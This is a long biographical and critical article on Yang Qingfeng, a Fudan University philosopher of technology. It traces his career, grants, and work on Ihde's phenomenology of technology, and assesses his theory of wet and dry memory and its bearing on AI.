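# Yang Qingfeng: career and work of a philosopher of technology at Fudan University

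## Education, university posts and professional roles

Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰, born 1974) is a Chinese philosopher of technology and a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he works at the Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future. He previously taught at Shanghai University, where he also chaired the philosophy department. His earlier work on technology belongs to phenomenology, the tradition begun by Edmund Husserl that describes how things appear in experience. Since the mid-2010s he has written more about memory, data and artificial intelligence.

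Most of the public information about Yang's career comes from Fudan and from author notes in Chinese journals. The fullest account is Fudan University's *Qingfeng Yang* (2026), an English staff profile posted on 3 February 2026. Its publication list stops at 2022, so other parts may also be out of date. The School of Philosophy's page, Fudan University's *Yang, Qingfeng*, repeats the same text, so it can't be used to verify the profile.

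### What "dialectics of nature" means in China

According to Fudan, Yang is secretary-general of a Shanghai society for the "dialectics of nature" (自然辩证法), and five of the forty articles the university lists for him appeared in the journal *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*. The phrase comes from Friedrich Engels, who used it for an unfinished work in which he argued that nature, like history, develops through contradictions. In China it became the name of an academic field, which grew much broader than Engels's thesis.

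Liu's (2026) history of Chinese philosophy of technology, *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据*, begins in June 1956, when the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research group on dialectics of nature under Yu Guangyuan. A journal followed in October, and engineers wrote for it from the beginning. Early in 1957 it published articles on method in technology by Qian Xuesen, a founder of engineering cybernetics, and the philosopher Chen Changshu. In 1960 a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology analysed the design of a modular machine tool as a case of "internal contradiction". Mao Zedong took an interest, and the Party journal *Red Flag* reprinted the article. A national meeting in Harbin the same year extended the field from the basic sciences to engineering, agriculture and medicine.

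Philosophy of technology separated slowly from the dialectics of nature. Liu dates its start as an organised discipline to November 1985, when its first national conference met in Chengdu. Over the next three decades, Chinese scholars translated and discussed a great deal of Western work. Liu finds that phenomenology, hermeneutics and science studies had become the main methods in the doctoral monographs that Northeastern University in Shenyang published from 2005 onwards. A scholar who holds office in a dialectics of nature society may therefore work mainly on Husserl or Heidegger, as Yang largely did in his first fifteen years. Liu also describes a strong return to Marx's own texts since 2015, so the older meaning of "dialectics of nature" persists.

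### Doctorate and the Shanghai University years

The earliest firm date in Yang's career is 1 February 2005, when the journal *Science, Technology and Dialectics* received his paper *技术与实践* (2005) ("Technology and Practice"). The author note describes him as a native of Baishui in Shaanxi province, a lecturer in philosophy at Shanghai University's School of Social Sciences, and a doctor of philosophy. Fudan's profile and the author notes do not name the university, year, subject or supervisor of his doctorate, which remain unknown.

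The paper gives a fair idea of Yang's position at about thirty. A Shanghai grant for work on Marx's philosophy of technology funded it, and the journal had "dialectics" in its title, but the argument is mostly about Heidegger. Yang asks why philosophy *must* concern itself with technology. He objects to a popular answer, that philosophy had turned from theory to practice and was therefore bound to meet technology, which is practical by nature. Yang argues that Heidegger, the thinker usually credited with this turn, never replaced theory with practice but looked for something more basic that would support both. If practice itself needs a foundation, it cannot be the foundation of technology. Yang prefers to explain philosophy's interest in technology through what he calls the "end of philosophy", the point at which philosophy gives itself over to everyday, empirical questions. He admits at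 the end of the paper that he has no satisfying account of what technology's metaphysical basis would be.

He was still at the School of Social Sciences in April 2006, when he submitted *物质身体、文化身体与技术身体* (2007), an article on the American philosopher Don Ihde's theory of the human body, to Shanghai University's journal. Fudan describes him as a former chairman of Shanghai University's philosophy department but gives no years for the post, and the year of his promotion to professor is also uncertain. He published an introduction to the phenomenology of technology in 2005, a study of technology and the experience of nearness in 2011, and *翱翔的信天翁* ("The Flying Albatross"), a book on Ihde, in 2015.

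According to Fudan's profile, he went abroad twice in this period, to Dartmouth College in the United States in 2012–2013 and to Swinburne University of Technology in Australia in 2017. The profile lists no host, department or topic for either visit. Nothing on record links the Australian visit to the turn to AI that Yang dates to the same year.

### Fudan and its institute

Yang had moved to Fudan by September 2020, and probably by November 2019. His paper *记忆研究中的心理主义及其当代超越*, on the dominance of psychology in memory research, appeared in September 2020 with an author note that lists him as a professor and doctoral supervisor at Fudan's Centre for Biomedical Ethics. The journal received the paper on 20 November 2019, but authors can correct an affiliation before publication, so only the later date is certain.

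Yang is now based at the CAST–FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future. CAST is the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies, and FDU is Fudan University. According to Fudan's *Wang Guoyu*, the philosopher Wang Guoyu has directed the institute since November 2022 and the Centre for Biomedical Ethics since November 2016. Yang therefore kept the same director when his affiliation changed from the centre to the institute. The change looks more like a reorganisation within one group of ethicists than a new job, though Fudan does not describe it that way.

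Much of the institute's work reflects the career of its director, Wang. She studied in Berlin, took her doctorate at Dalian University of Technology in a joint programme with Stuttgart, and taught in Dalian until 2017. Liu counts Dalian among the three universities behind the "Northeast school" of Chinese philosophy of technology, which developed around engineering faculties. Wang has led projects on the ethics of precision medicine and on governing research integrity. From December 2023 to December 2024 she held a Shanghai grant on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it. She also advises officials as a member of a national medical ethics subcommittee and of Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics and governance.

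The staff reflect those interests. Yu Yang, a junior fellow, joined in October 2025 to work on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces and the philosophy of mind (Fudan University, *Yu Yang*, 2026). Yang Qingfeng came to applied ethics from philosophy of technology, phenomenology and memory studies, which Fudan lists as his fields. On 26 April 2025 he hosted a session at Fudan titled "Ultraintelligent Machine, Technical Imagination and Human Future", where he stressed the value of critical voices in AI governance.

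Yang is also a researcher at the Global AI Innovation Governance Center (全球人工智能创新治理中心). He lists both this post and his professorship at the institute in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026), an article on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Fudan reposted the article in June 2026, which makes it the most recent evidence of where he works.

### Societies, editing and translation

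Fudan's English profile lists Yang as secretary-general of the "Shanghai Nature of Dialectics Association", an awkward translation of 上海市自然辩证法研究会, the Shanghai Society for Dialectics of Nature. The society is active, since Tongji University lists one of its own philosophers of science as a member from January 2022 to the present. It is less clear whether Yang still holds the office, because the profile mentions it in a sentence that begins "He was also the Former chairman", and the same "was" applies to the society posts that follow. The profile's publication list ends in 2022, so the safest reading is that he had the post by about that time.

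The same sentence lists him as a member of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) and the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology (EASST). These are the two main international associations for science studies, which examines how science and technology work as social activities. Scholars join both by paying dues, so membership shows his interests and is not a particular distinction. His membership has the same dating problem.

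Fudan lists no editorial post and no published translation for Yang. A profile this short could easily leave them out.

### Research grants

Eight grants appear on the Fudan profile. In order of starting date, with the English titles lightly corrected, they are:

| Years | Project | Funder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004–2006 | Marxist philosophy of technology in the context of existentialism | Shanghai Science and Education Committee |
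| 2004–2007 | New trends in social constructivism after the Sokal affair | National Social Science Foundation |
| 2009–2010 | The experience of spatial closeness in modern technology | National Planning Office of Philosophy and Social Science |
| 2009–2012 | The role of technology in the constitution of human spatiality | Shanghai Science and Education Committee |
| 2010–2012 | Don Ihde's phenomenology of technology | Shanghai Planning Office of Philosophy and Social Science |
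| 2013–2016 | Imaging technology and the phenomenology of the image | Ministry of Education |
| 2014–2017 | The constitution of experience and the development of imaging technology | National Planning Office of Philosophy and Social Science |
| 2020–2025 | Human enhancement technology from the perspective of humanism | National Planning Office of Philosophy and Social Science |

The second project is named after the physicist Alan Sokal, who in 1996 published a deliberately nonsensical article in a cultural studies journal and started a long dispute over whether scientific knowledge is a social construction. Yang's funded work then moved to space, then to Ihde, then to images. The last grant, number 20&ZD045, is unlike the others. It concerns the use of drugs, devices or other techniques to change human capacities beyond treating illness, and it began after a gap of about three years, around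 the time he appears at a centre for biomedical ethics.

Fudan's profile of Yang lists eight projects under "Funding" but does not state his role in any of them. His 2020 paper on memory research acknowledges a major national grant, 17ZDA028, that is missing from the list. The omission suggests that he listed only projects he headed and that someone else headed 17ZDA028, but the profile may simply be incomplete.

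Grant titles are also a loose guide to what he wrote. In *基于传统语境的技术反思路径及其重建*, Yang (2017) acknowledged the Ministry of Education grant for imaging technology, but the paper is about Chinese thought. He argues that modern technology threatens the mind (心) and human nature (性), which Chinese philosophers took to be the ground of being human, and that classical debates about mind and things, or principle and things, can reveal the damage. The mismatch is larger for his work on memory. Half of the 24 articles that Fudan lists for 2015 to 2022 have "memory" in the title, but none of the eight grants does.

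### How Yang describes his route to AI

In an interview with Fudan's media centre, published in June 2025 (Zhou, 2025, *Bridging Minds and Machines*), Yang said that he came to technology "quite serendipitously". He had begun with classical philosophical texts and found a gap between them and the sciences. To bridge it, he read popular science for the general idea, then went back to the original papers. In time he began to apply philosophical frameworks to new technologies, which led him to what he called his true passion, the ethics of technology.

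The early record mostly supports his account. The 2005 paper cites Kant, Hegel, Heidegger, Gadamer and some general works on technology and the history of psychology, but no engineering sources. At least one early article, from 2006, is an exception to this bookish start. It discusses how people argued over an engineering project to stop water seeping away in Beijing's Yuanmingyuan Park.

Yang said he entered the philosophy of AI in 2017, "about the same time when Artificial Intelligence became a national strategy". The Chinese government issued its national AI development plan that July. In the interview, he gave a patriotic reason for the work as well as an intellectual one, saying that China needs scientists with a philosophical mind to use technology better and to cope with the challenges it may bring. He cited Marx as a model, describing him as someone who studied the technologies of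 his day and drew from them a method for understanding society.

His publications are consistent with that date. The first article on Fudan's list with AI in its title appeared in November 2018 and presents the philosophy of memory as a key to AI. He had already written about digital memory in a July 2015 newspaper piece, so the move into AI was a smaller change than the interview suggests. His book on memory studies and artificial intelligence followed in 2020.

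## Books on the phenomenology of technology, 2005–2015

Before he turned to AI, Yang published three books on the phenomenology of technology, in 2005, 2011 and 2015. The last is a study of Don Ihde, whose ideas Yang discussed and sometimes attacked throughout those years. No contents list or independent review of any of the three has turned up. The best evidence for what Yang thought is therefore the articles he wrote alongside them and, for the 2015 book, a preface by Ihde.

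### How phenomenologists describe a telephone call

A phenomenologist describes a telephone call as the caller experiences it, leaving aside the engineer's explanation of sound that becomes an electrical signal and then sound again. The caller hears a friend, perhaps a tired or impatient one, and pays no attention to a vibrating membrane. The voice is at the caller's ear, but the friend is in another city and the caller cannot see the friend's face.

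Husserl used eidetic variation to find the essential features of an experience: he imagined the experience changed in one respect after another to see what has to stay. In *The phenomenology of telephone space*, Backhaus uses six such variations to describe how speakers attend to their surroundings through a call. Backhaus's main claim is that a call creates a "bi-localized" space, a single conversation in two places at once. For example, a caller who asks about a noise at the other end is attending to a room he isn't in.

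Ihde kept the close description but put the device at its centre. In his account, people almost, but never completely, stop noticing a device while they use it, which he calls "quasi-transparency". Wu (2015), in *Self-awareness in Technological Mediation Experience*, describes its structure as magnification and reduction together. The telephone magnifies the reach of the voice and reduces the friend to a voice. Wu thinks Ihde is wrong to treat people's self-awareness while using a device as looking back at oneself as an object, which someone absorbed in a phone call hardly does.

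Ihde called his revised approach postphenomenology. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews described it as "something of the master-concept" in the lectures Ihde gave at Peking University in 2006. In *Postphenomenology and Technoscience*, the book of those lectures, Ihde aims to rid phenomenology of its subjectivism and its gloomy view of science and technology.

Ihde also gave up the search for essences. Husserl expected his variations to end in one essence, but Ihde kept finding several stable results, which he called multistability. Applied to technology, the term means that one artefact can have several stable uses and meanings. In the 1890s, for instance, subscribers in Paris and Budapest listened to opera and news by telephone. Backhaus's two-place conversation doesn't fit that use, because the singers couldn't hear the subscriber. Conversation is therefore one of several stable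 uses of the telephone, although it became the dominant one.

### The 2005 book and an early quarrel with Ihde

Fudan University lists Yang's first book as *Introduction to Phenomenology of Technology*, from Shanghai Sanlian Press. Its Chinese title and its argument remain unconfirmed. The closest evidence of the argument is an article from the same year, "Technology and Practice", in which Yang denied that practice could be the foundation of technology.

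Yang starts there with the most common reason for philosophers to study technology, which is that it has changed human life so much. Zwier and de Boer (2024) point out in their *Introduction* to phenomenology's legacy in the field that textbooks still tend to open this way. Yang finds the reason too weak because it makes technology's place in philosophy an accident. If something else had changed human life as much, philosophers would have studied that instead.

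Yang attributes the next argument, which is based on philosophy's turn to practice, to Ihde. He calls it tempting but rejects it. Yang thus thought Ihde was mistaken about the most basic question in the field ten years before his own book on Ihde.

Yang considers Heidegger's explanation stronger than Ihde's but still defective, though his reading of Heidegger is loose. He distinguishes what nature brings forth by itself, such as an opening flower, from what people force out of nature, and he counts houses and tables as forced. Heidegger used the harsher term only for modern technology and thought of a craftsman's table as a gentler kind of bringing forth.

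Near the end he asks whether experience could be the foundation instead, but leaves the question open. The word "experience" recurs in the titles of his articles, books and grants over the next ten years, though to call his later work an attempt to answer the question would oversimplify it.

### The three bodies

Yang's next article on Ihde, *Material Body, Cultural Body and Technological Body* (2007), is much more sympathetic and credits him with a theory of three bodies. The material body is the body of flesh that Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty described. People normally see and reach from it rather than look at it, and "here" means wherever it is. The cultural body comes from Michel Foucault and other critics of phenomenology, who studied how customs and institutions shape people physically, for example when an army drills recruits until they stand and walk like soldiers. The technological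 body is the body as technology constructs it.

Yang presents the third body as a further advance in the criticism of instrumentalism, the view that technology is merely a tool. He states this conclusion in one sentence, but his reasoning can be reconstructed. Instrumentalists assume that a person already has senses, abilities and aims before picking up a tool, and can put it down again unchanged. If technology helps to make the body that perceives and acts, however, the user is not fully formed before using the tool, and instrumentalism is wrong about the user as well as the tool. In a 2005 footnote, Yang had already complained that people who define technology by the making and using of tools can't explain its part in human existence.

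Merleau-Ponty had already described a blind man's stick as an extension of touch, so the material body was never quite free of technology. Ihde's third body may therefore be mostly a change of emphasis. The argument also suits some devices better than others. Someone who has worn a hearing aid for years perceives through it all day, but a hammer used twice a year is probably still just a tool.

Yang did more than explain Ihde's ideas. Fudan University lists a 2009 article by Yang on the "paradox" in Ihde's instrumental realism, the view that scientific instruments put people in touch with real things. Yang published another article that year on the ethical problems modern technology raises for the physical body, so his interest in ethics began well before his move to Fudan.

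### Closeness without nearness: the 2011 book

Yang's second book is *现代技术下的空间拉近体验*, literally "The Experience of Space Drawn Near under Modern Technology". The China Social Sciences Press in Beijing published it in 2011. Fudan's English title, *Reflections on Spatial Closeness Experience in Modern Technology*, nearly matches the title of Yang's 2009–2010 national grant, so the book very likely came from that project.

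In the Chinese wording, *lājìn* (拉近) means to pull something closer, so it refers to closeness that somebody or something creates. *Tǐyàn* (体验) means lived experience, whereas *jīngyàn* (经验), the word Yang had used in 2005, also covers experience in the merely empirical sense. The book is evidently about what happens to lived experience when modern technology brings distant things close.

Heidegger had made this a classic problem in his 1950 lecture "The Thing", where he observed that aircraft and radio were shrinking every distance without bringing anything nearer. A telephone brings a friend's voice close, for example, yet the caller may hang up feeling further away than before. In Ihde's less gloomy account, every device magnifies some things and reduces others, and people can find out which in each case. It is uncertain which of the two Yang sided with in the book.

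In 2009 Yang published an article on the experience of spatial closeness and another, "Voice and Image", on the telephone. In 2010 he wrote about how a bridge acquires its meaning, and in 2012 about how things are represented in space. His boldest claim is in the title of a 2008 article, "Spatiality: A Priori Root of Technology and Its Progress". "A priori" here means prior to any particular experience. The idea seems to be that people build roads and telephones only because they already live in a world where things are near or far. Spatiality was thus a candidate for the metaphysical basis of technology, which Yang had been unable to identify in 2005.

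The idea that technology changes how near and far feel is in slight tension with the 2011 book. It implies that at least part of human spatiality depends on technology, but technology can't produce spatiality if spatiality is its root. Yang could hold both views by separating a basic sense of space, which everyone has, from the distances people experience, which vary with their devices.

Yang returned to the subject a decade later in *The Spatiality of Metaverse* (2022), where he objects that people usually understand the metaverse as a virtual space in a purely technical sense. He asks instead how people enter that space, where its boundaries lie and what their experience of it is based on.

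### *The Flying Albatross* (2015)

The China Social Sciences Press also published the third book, whose full title is *翱翔的信天翁：唐·伊德技术现象学研究* ("The Flying Albatross: A Study of Don Ihde's Phenomenology of Technology").

Ihde explains the albatross in his preface to Yang's book. In Coleridge's *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, a sailor shoots an albatross and has to wear the corpse round his neck. In a 2003 chapter, Ihde used the dead bird as a metaphor for the mistaken belief, which had weighed on him for some thirty years, that phenomenology is subjectivist and hostile to science. Postphenomenology was his way of getting rid of that burden. He writes that Yang has "re-animated" the albatross so that it flies again. The image suits Yang, who was still using Husserl's concepts in his work on pictures.

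Ihde calls Yang's approach "unique" because it traces Ihde's whole development back to his early work on sound, *Listening and Voice* (1976). Ihde accepts this only in part. He agrees that the book was his first original work in phenomenology and contained some examples of technologies, but adds that the period was "more widely productive". He points to *Experimental Phenomenology* (1977), where multistability originated, and to *Technics and Praxis* (1979), which others often cite as the first English-language book in the philosophy of technology.

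Other scholars have started elsewhere. Wen (2012), in *Phenomenology of Science Hermeneuted by Technology*, a doctoral thesis at Xiamen University, derives Ihde's thought from pragmatism, phenomenology and hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation). Wen is mainly interested in Ihde as a philosopher of science who held that technology comes before science. *The Critical Ihde* (Ihde, 2023), a selection edited by Robert Rosenberger, opens with a chapter on auditory phenomenology and has another on auditory technologies. That gives Yang's choice some support, although sound may come first there only because Ihde wrote about it early.

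Ihde also describes the book as the "first interpretation of my works in a book in Chinese", but Liu (2026), in *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, lists an earlier one, Cao Jidong's *伊德技术哲学解析* ("An Analysis of Ihde's Philosophy of Technology"), published in 2013 in Northeastern University's series of doctoral monographs. Northeastern hosted Ihde on his first visit to China, in 2004. Wen's thesis is earlier still and includes a letter from Ihde in an appendix, so Ihde knew of at least one other long Chinese study in progress.

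Later in the preface he claims more narrowly that Yang is the first to write a "systematic interpretive book" on his work as a whole. That may be right, but Cao's title is at least as broad as Yang's subtitle, and only a comparison of the two books could settle the question.

Ihde's preface is not an independent review, because he is the subject of the book. He was understandably "grateful and respectful", and he discusses the book's starting point without assessing its arguments. The preface is good evidence of what he meant by the albatross, but poor evidence of how well Yang understood him or how the book compares with other Chinese work.

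### Images and imaging technology

Yang began publishing articles on images in 2011, the year the book on closeness came out. The 2009 article on the telephone, whose title includes both voice and image, already connects the two subjects.

Yang began with the consciousness of pictures. Husserl held that looking at a photograph of a friend involves three things: the sheet of paper, the small figure that appears on it, and the friend. These conflict with one another. The figure is a few centimetres tall and perhaps grey, unlike the friend, and it seems to stand in a space of its own, although the paper is flat. Yang used this vocabulary in a 2013 article on the "various conflicts" in image consciousness. In 2014 he criticised a "cognitive assumption" in theories of how pictures represent.

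CT scanners complicate Husserl's scheme because they produce pictures of what nobody could see from any position, and doctors have to learn to read them. The scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer calculates a cross-section from the measurements. In *21世纪的技术科学* ("Technoscience in the 21st Century"), Ihde (2014) argues that the giant industrial machines Heidegger had in mind no longer lead technological change. He gives more weight to small electronic technologies, above all imaging, which he thinks has already transformed science. He discusses both CT scanning and the mobile phone in this short article.

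In 2015 Yang himself wrote about an unusual case, the "imaging experiments" of Patrick Suppes, an American philosopher of science. He probably meant Suppes's later attempts to recognise words and simple pictures from recordings of brain waves. Such a recording is even further from a photograph than a CT scan is, because it is supposed to make visible what someone hears or sees.

Yang's work on images has much in common with his work on space. A telephone, a photograph and a scanner all bring within reach something that is far away or hidden, and all leave something out. Yang also used the concept of "constitution" for both topics. A 2009 grant was for the role of technology in the "constitution" of human spatiality, and a 2014 grant was for the "constitution" of experience and the development of imaging. Constitution is Husserl's term for the way experience builds up a stable object out of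 changing appearances. Husserl attributed this process to consciousness, but Yang's grant titles also include technology in it, much as Ihde's concept of the third body does.

In *The Reflective Approach to Technology and its Reconstruction* (2017), the article on Chinese thought partly funded by an imaging grant, Yang distinguishes the critique of technology, which concerns its social and ethical effects, from reflection on its nature and value. He expects this reflection to lead to questions about norms, which phenomenologists of perception can usually leave aside. His work on images was also changing direction by then, and his 2018 article on film is titled "From Perception to Memory".

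## Memory as a subject in its own right, and its bearing on AI

Yang first wrote about memory in connection with cities. The earliest title on memory listed by Fudan University is a 2011 chapter on "urban memory" in a volume about Shanghai after the World Expo. Yang published the newspaper piece on digital memory in 2015, an article on urban space and the memory of the subject in 2016, and one on the digitisation of history, cognition and memory in 2017. Judging by their titles, these works still treated memory as one aspect of another topic, such as a city or a digital archive.

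That changed in September 2017, when Yang complained in *Memory Studies in Modern Philosophy* (2017) that "the fire of memory goes out in the stove of philosophy". He argued that historians, psychologists and neuroscientists had new methods, while philosophers still relied on the reflection and description that Henri Bergson and Husserl had used a century earlier. Other fields had developed concepts such as collective memory and cross-cultural memory, but in his view philosophers had only sorted memory into types. Nor did they lead any of the practical work, from commemorations to laboratory experiments. Yang thought philosophers had forgotten about memory because of their pursuit of knowledge and truth. He wanted them to return to memory as people experience it and ask how that experience is put together.

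Yang's complaint is too sweeping, and fits phenomenology better than philosophy as a whole. Felipe De Brigard in 2014 and Kourken Michaelian in 2016 had already argued that remembering is a form of imagining, in which the mind simulates a past event much as it simulates a future one. In *Aphantasia and Imageless Episodic Memory* (2026), Lai and Chen discuss this theory as a rebellious but serious position in today's philosophy of memory.

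He soon connected memory with AI. Fudan gives the title of his November 2018 article as "Philosophy of Memory: A Key to encode AI", though "decode" would make more sense. In 2019 and 2020 he published articles on human memory and the "intelligence revolution", on labour, memory and intelligent machines, and on the relation between memory and intelligence, as well as the book *Memory Studies and Artificial Intelligence* (Shanghai University Press, 2020). No contents list or review of the book has turned up, so its structure and main claim remain unknown. The titles suggest that Yang thought people could not understand machine intelligence without a theory of memory, but the details have to come from his papers and a later interview.

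### Why not start with psychology?

*Psychologism in Memory Studies and Its Beyond* (Yang, 2020) uses "psychologism" to mean the mistake of assuming that the study of memory has to start from psychology. In Husserl's day, the word meant the view that the laws of logic are facts about how people happen to think. Husserl objected that such facts hold only roughly, whereas a law of logic has no exceptions.

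Yang objects that experimental psychologists have moved away from what memory originally meant. In a word-list test, for example, an experimenter gives someone a hundred words in the morning and counts how many the person can repeat the next day. The count is a fair measure of storage, but it leaves out what it is like to have a past and why having one matters to people.

Yang describes two existing ways to overcome psychologism. Natural scientists reduce psychological phenomena to biology and physics, then settle questions about them by experiment. He thinks this risks a return to the limits of logical positivism, which accepted only statements people could check by observation or prove by logic. Phenomenologists criticise psychology from the standpoint of experience, and Yang thinks they tend to ignore new scientific results.

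His criticism of phenomenologists is fair, and more striking because he is one of them. His criticism of natural scientists is weaker, because a neuroscientist can study how cells store a memory without believing that every other question about memory is meaningless.

In 2020, Yang proposed returning to "memory itself" and treating it as a main feature of human existence. He supplied a method for this goal in *Memory Enhancement, Memory and States of Life* (2026), where he starts from empirical cases of drugs and devices that alter memory and works back to what they presuppose, citing Thomas Aquinas and Hegel as precedents. This lets him use a good deal of neuroscience without making it the foundation.

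### The attachment view

"Memory enhancement" can mean retaining more, changing the content of a memory, acquiring a false memory, or improving retrieval. Yang asks what "memory" means in each case. He finds that researchers usually treat memory enhancement as a branch of cognitive enhancement, and he blames this on what he calls the attachment view of memory (记忆附属论), the idea that memory is merely a subordinate part of perception or cognition.

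He had set out three forms of this view in a 2018 article: memory as a source of knowledge, as a low stage of cognition, and as what lingers after a perception. Only the last two clearly make memory subordinate. Someone who knows that a shop closes at six because she remembers the sign is using memory as a source of knowledge, but she needn't think memory is nothing more than that.

Philosophers still approach memory through knowledge. Yu's *Multisensory Memory and Its Challenges and Revision to Mnemonic Causal Theory*, published in the same journal issue, starts from the traditional theory that memory can be a source of knowledge only if a causal chain links the past experience to the present representation. Yu replaces the chain with a network but still wants to explain what makes memory reliable.

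Yang also finds two assumptions behind techniques for editing memories. One is that a memory sits in the mind like an object in a container until someone retrieves it. (In 2016 he had written an article against the similar idea that social space is a container.) The other is that a memory is information that scientists can process. He replies that memories mix with people's feelings and knowledge and help them grow. His main example is the 2016 film *Criminal*, in which the CIA implants another man's memories in a violent convict, who gradually takes on that man's affections too. The film illustrates Yang's view but, because it is fiction, is not evidence for it.

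### Six conceptions of memory

Yang sorts the history of philosophy into six conceptions of memory:

| Memory as | What it amounts to | Thinkers he draws on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace | A mark that an event leaves on the soul, the body or some other material | Plato, Paul Ricoeur, Richard Semon |
| Representation of time | Awareness of something as past | Aristotle, Bertrand Russell |
| Act | Bringing something absent before the mind | Husserl |
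| Capacity | A power to keep the past or call it back | Husserl, Eric Voegelin |
| Ethical practice | Something people ought to do | Aristotle on recollection |
| Expression of life | Part of being alive | Aristotle, Aquinas |

The idea of memory as a trace is the oldest and the most important for enhancement. Plato compared memory to a block of wax that takes an impression. Neuroscientists such as Susumu Tonegawa now look for "engram cells", brain cells that hold the trace of a particular memory. Yang objects that a foreign mark somehow has to become part of the soul, and that a mark alone does not refer to time. A scratch on a table, for example, does not by itself indicate that it is old.

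Yang's category of memory as an act includes a recent scientific proposal that memory exists to improve decisions. On this account, forgetting is useful because it clears out outdated information and stops people from fitting their expectations too closely to one past case. If memory is instead understood as the recovery of the past, forgetting looks like a failure.

Yang's case for memory as an ethical practice is the weakest part of the survey. Aristotle described recollection as a search that involves inference, and Yang suggests that once we break remembering down into searching and inferring, no separate act of remembering is left. But an activity can consist of smaller acts and still exist, as a walk consists of steps. Yang also says that physics has shown the passage of time to be an illusion, and concludes that the past doesn't exist. Philosophers who deny that time passes, though,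 usually hold that past events are as real as present ones. The more modest claim that people can have a duty to remember, for instance after an atrocity, doesn't depend on either argument.

Yang thinks the first four conceptions each capture only part of memory because they treat it as a function of the body or mind. He expects a complete account to come from the last conception, memory as an expression of life.

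### From Aristotle to wet and dry memory

Aristotle counted waking and sleeping, youth and old age, and life and death among the basic attributes of living things. He also thought that all living bodies combine hot or cold with dry or wet. He associated life with heat and moisture, and death with cold and dryness. A living branch, for example, is full of sap but dries out when it dies.

Yang adds the premise that memory is an organic part of life, so kinds of memory should correspond to attributes of life. On this view, the memory of a fresh experience is "wet" (湿记忆), meaning rich and vivid but jumbled and easily lost. Over time it weakens, and the mind encodes, sorts and stores it. It then becomes "dry" (干记忆), which is less vivid but orderly and easier to retrieve.

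Suppose a woman tells a friend over dinner that she is moving to Chengdu. That night he remembers the noise of the restaurant, her nervous laugh and three half-finished stories, though not in the right order. Five years later he may remember only the fact that she moved to Chengdu in 2021.

Yang asks why memory should be called wet or dry when psychologists already divide cognition into hot and cold. In her work on depression, Barbara Sahakian at Cambridge called abstract thinking "cold" and thinking that involves emotion and reward "hot". Yang thinks the term "hot cognition" is confused because it treats emotion as a kind of cognition. He reserves "wet" and "dry" for memory because the terms come from life.

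Yang takes wet and dry from Aristotle's division between life and death, even though he calls that division too simple because it leaves out illness. He proposes three states of life instead: ordinary, diseased and enhanced. He also faults the standard psychological classifications for ignoring memory during sleep and illness, but wet and dry have no obvious place for either.

### Does the division hold up?

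Psychologists usually separate short-term memory, which can hold a telephone number for a few seconds, from long-term memory, which may last for life. Working memory keeps information available while someone uses it, as in mental arithmetic. Within long-term memory, semantic memory covers general facts, such as Lai and Chen's example that Kafka died in 1924. Episodic memory covers events a person lived through at a particular time and place, and procedural memory covers skills such as cycling. Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of their own life and includes episodes and facts.

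Yang classes semantic and procedural memory as dry, and episodic memory as wet, especially when it is autobiographical. He also says that wet memory corresponds to short-term memory. These two statements conflict, because episodic memories can be long-term. The listener, for example, might remember his friend's nervous laugh for forty years.

Yang concedes that working memory doesn't fit the division between wet and dry memory. He says working memory is defined by how long information lasts, whereas wet and dry describe content. But short-term memory is also defined by duration, so by the same reasoning it can't be wet.

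A 2021 study by Fraser Milton's team at Exeter, which Lai and Chen summarise, offers some evidence on whether memories dry out. The researchers interviewed people about their lives and separated details of the events themselves, such as places and feelings, from general facts. Among people with ordinary mental imagery, event details made up 74 per cent of the total for distant events and 69 per cent for recent ones. If age dried every memory, the figure for distant events should be clearly lower. Among people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will or find it hard, the figures were 48 per cent for distant events and 56 per cent for recent ones, which is the direction Yang would expect. But an interview can only cover what people still remember, so the figures leave out the many dinners that have faded completely.

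The qualities that Yang groups under "wet" can also occur separately. In a 2024 experiment at Cambridge that Lai and Chen describe, 20 people with aphantasia and 27 without it tried to restore the colours of objects they had seen earlier. Those with aphantasia rated their memories as much less vivid, yet recalled the colours as often and as precisely as the others did.

Procedural memory is an awkward case too. In the 2026 paper, Yang says dry memories, including skills, carry little meaning and stir up no "ripples". But *Brain Computer Interfaces, Memory Enhancement, and Incomplete Identity* (Yang, 2025) argues that the motor memory of a body joined to a device shapes who a person is. If so, procedural memory, which includes motor memory, can hardly carry as little meaning as the 2026 paper suggests.

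The distinction between wet and dry memory therefore fails as a classification. Sorting memories by content mostly renames the difference between episodic memory and the rest, while lasting personal memories are misclassified if the sorting is by age. The distinction works better as a description of a change that some memories undergo, such as the memory of the dinner that is reduced to a fact. Psychologists already study that change under the name "semanticisation".

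Even in this reduced form, the division doesn't refute the attachment view. A dry memory looks much like knowledge, so a defender of the view could accept everything Yang writes about drying and add that memory is the stage experience passes through before it becomes knowledge.

Yang admits that cognition helps memory form. The letters "aabcsrtt" are hard to remember until someone notices that they spell "abstract". He concludes that cognitive enhancement belongs under memory enhancement, the reverse of the usual order. But the example shows only that cognition helps memory, not that it is part of memory. It could equally show memory helping cognition, because a person has to remember the word "abstract" to notice it. Memory and cognition seem to depend on each other, which counts equally against placing either one under the other. Yang acknowledges that his treatment of memory and life is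 still open to dispute.

### What AI remembers

In the June 2025 interview with Zhou, Yang explained what the study of memory could contribute to AI. He said that modern research presents memory as selective reconstruction, whereas people used to compare it to words carved in stone that slowly wear away. Memories with strong emotions last longer, and the past guides a person's sense of what is relevant now. He thought this idea of relevance could also apply to AI.

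He then claimed that the AI of the time "cannot achieve long-term memory", since a large language model has trouble remembering every conversation it has had. He also claimed that it handles semantic memory well but has difficulty with procedural and episodic memory. These types of memory are categories from psychology, so Yang still relies on the discipline he didn't want to start from. He thought AI needed to improve in both respects.

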